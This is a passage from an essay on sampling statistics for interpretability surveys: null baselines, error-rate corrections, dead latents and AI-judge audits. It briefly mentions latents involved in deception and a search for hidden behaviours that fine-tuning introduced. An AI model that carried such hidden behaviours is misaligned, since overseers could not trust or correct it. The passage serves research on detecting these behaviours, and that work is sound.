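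The correction largely removes the difference between a strict and a lenient rule for combining the annotators' judgments, as long as the same rule applies to the random sentences. If a pattern counts when either annotator sees one, the observed shares rise to 88% for neurons and 52% for random sentences. The corrected share is then 84% if sensitivity is still 95%, or 75% if the looser rule catches every real pattern.

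Using random directions as the null gives a very different answer. Both annotators found patterns for 82% of these directions, slightly more than for neurons, so neurons show no excess over this null. Using 82% as the false-positive rate in the formula gives a negative result. The formula fails here because it assumes that nulls have no pattern, but the top sentences for a random direction in BERT often do have something in common. Comparing the two percentages directly makes more sense. Random directions lead by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points, so a larger study could still find that neurons do better.

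Each null answers its own question:

- **Random sentences:** do a unit's top examples have more in common than any ten sentences would?
- **Random directions:** are neurons easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of neurons?
- **Units from a network with random weights:** did training produce the patterns?

A survey can include all three. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, several useful nulls need no retraining, and randomly rotating a layer's activations takes at most one pass through the network.

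The correction works poorly when clean units are rare and the nulls are few. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey of HIV in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the test gave a false positive for 1 of 32 people without HIV, so about 3% of participants would test positive even if none had the virus. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the false-positive rate is based on only 32 people. For one collection in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the error rates used in the correction was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected estimates were below zero.

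Researchers also can't safely borrow error rates from another survey. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined AI judges that graded the answers of two language models. For biology questions, one judge's sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.53 for one model's answers but by only 0.18 for the other's. This difference is the denominator of the formula, so small errors in the rates change the estimate much more when the difference is small. Misjudging the false-positive rate by two percentage points shifts an estimate of 50% by about one point if the difference is 0.8, but by roughly ten points if it is 0.1. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

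The same thing could happen when comparing neurons with latents, or frequent latents with rare ones. Raters may find it easier to imagine a pattern in the few examples available for a rare latent, so each group needs its own nulls and known positives.

### Dead and rare latents

Some latents are active too rarely for anyone to judge them. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a language model in 256-token passages and counted how often each latent was active. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents per layer, an average of 15% were never active and 30% were active no more than 200 times. The share that were never active fell to 5% with 1,024-token passages, and to 1% with 256-token passages from a collection closer to the dictionary's training data. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, about 10% were active fewer than 200 times on the original web text.

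A latent is "dead" only with respect to a particular collection of text, so a survey that drops inactive latents changes its population by an amount that depends on the texts. If 15% of a dictionary's latents are inactive and 80% of the active ones are clean, the clean share of the whole dictionary could be anywhere from 68%, if none of the inactive latents would prove clean, to 83%, if all of them would.

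Reporting this range is more honest than choosing one end, and it shows when a survey has lost too much of its sample. In the sensitivity study that had to exclude 79% of the latents drawn from its largest dictionary, even a 90% success rate among the rest would mean a rate between 19% and 98% for all the latents drawn.

Researchers can narrow the range by using more text. A latent that is active 200 times in 10 million tokens is active about once in every 50,000, so collecting the 40 examples that Paulo and colleagues used to describe a latent would take about 2 million tokens. For a latent that is active once in a million tokens, it would take about 40 million. This only requires more computing time, but a latent that responds to something absent from the collection will stay inactive however much of it the researchers run.

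### A population that depends on the dictionary

A harder problem is that the population of latents depends on the dictionary's size and training run. Suppose a dictionary has 50 clean latents and 50 unclean ones, and a larger dictionary splits each clean latent into four more specific ones. The clean share rises from 50% to 80%, although the network hasn't changed. Training the same dictionary again from a different random start can also produce different latents. In Jedryszek and Crook's study, 56% of the best latents for particular amino acids reappeared in the other dictionaries, compared with about 15% of the best ones for a protein's local shape or function. A precise survey of one dictionary could therefore describe something that another training run would not reproduce.

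One response is to limit the claim to the dictionary that was sampled, and to name that dictionary. Another is to train several dictionaries, sample from each, and report how much the results differ. Weighting latents by activation also helps, because when a latent splits into four, the four together should have roughly the same activation as the original. In the example, if the clean and unclean latents had equal total activation before the split, the weighted share of clean latents would stay at about 50% afterwards.

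Surveying neurons avoids the problem because every researcher who studies a given network has the same list. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are about as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents, so dictionaries don't offer the much more compact description that would still make them the better choice. But a list of neurons omits the attention heads, and a dictionary leaves part of a layer's activity unexplained.

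### Importance and rare dangers

One objection to a survey is that it counts a trivial unit as much as a crucial one. Weighting units by activation partly addresses this, but a unit can be active often and have little effect. Researchers could instead weight each sampled unit by how much the model's predictions worsen when they switch it off. They would need to choose the measure in advance, because otherwise they could easily try several and report whichever gave the highest share of clean units.

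Reweighting a sample cannot make up for important units it missed. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one task. If a model has 450,000 neurons, a random sample of 300 has about a 6% chance of including at least one of a given 100. If ten latents in a dictionary of 100,000 are involved in deception, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. Finding none would only show, with 95% confidence, that such latents make up less than about 1% of the dictionary, so there could still be nearly 1,000 of them.

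Safety researchers therefore need targeted searches. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original versions to find the neurons behind behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced. This method is much better at finding hidden behaviours than random sampling, and it doesn't have to be representative to succeed. *The Dead Salmons* similarly doesn't apply its statistical requirements to exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them.

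A survey can include latents found by a targeted search without distorting its estimate. Suppose researchers list 50 latents that they consider relevant to safety before judging whether any are clean. They can put these in a separate group and examine all 50. Each latent then has an inclusion probability of 1 and represents only itself, so the group gets just 0.05% of the weight in an estimate for a dictionary of 100,000 latents.

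### Would labelling everything make sampling unnecessary?

Researchers sample to save labour, but AI has made that labour cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that an open language model could describe a million latents for about $200, and that testing the descriptions with one common method would cost roughly $6,800 more. Choi and colleagues have already described every feed-forward neuron in a Llama model. A census like this eliminates sampling error, provides a sampling frame and groups for later surveys, and gives people searching for a particular concept somewhere to start.

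A census removes only sampling error. Suppose that 60% of 100,000 latents are clean, and that an AI judge labels them all, passing 95% of the clean ones and 30% of the rest. The census will give 69%, and labelling another million latents from the same population would not bring it closer to 60%. If careful raters judged just 300 random latents, their estimate would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, but it would be centred on 60%.

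A census would leave other biases in place too. It records how units behave on texts that researchers chose, under one definition of "clean". Paulo and colleagues described latents from passages of 32 tokens, so they expected their method to miss the meaning of latents that track something over a longer stretch. They also found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. A census based only on inputs would count every such latent as a failure.

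An AI judge can also rank latents by interpretability much as people do, yet miscount how many are interpretable. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people and language models did the same odd-one-out test on 56 latents. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, but people mostly found the latents more interpretable than the models did. Such a judge would be useful for ranking latents, but its count of interpretable ones would probably be too low by human standards.

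The best design combines a census with a random audit. An AI judge labels every unit, people check a random sample without seeing its verdicts, and researchers subtract the judge's average error:

estimated share = share the judge calls clean − (judge's share − people's share, in the audit)

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge calls 90% of all latents clean, and people audit 500. They reject 40 latents that the judge accepted and accept 10 that it rejected, so the judge's figure is too high by about 30 in 500, or 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 84%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The audits alone would have given a margin of 3.2 points, and matching 2.7 without the judge would take about 200 more audits.

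The gain is modest, and it disappears if the judge is poor. If people and the judge disagreed on 100 of the 500 latents instead of 50, this estimate would be slightly less precise than one that ignored the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, recommend versions that give the judge less weight when it is less informative. They also show that, with large samples, even the simple version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same random audit.

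All of this assumes that the raters' verdicts are correct, but they often aren't. Oikarinen and colleagues found that online raters made mistakes on about 13% of images, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If only one of 1,000 images shows a lizard, a rater with that error rate will wrongly report lizards in about 130 of the others. A majority vote of three raters whose mistakes are independent would still produce about 46 errors. An audit therefore needs null units and known positives as much as the original survey did, and spending money on better raters may improve the estimate more than labelling another million latents.
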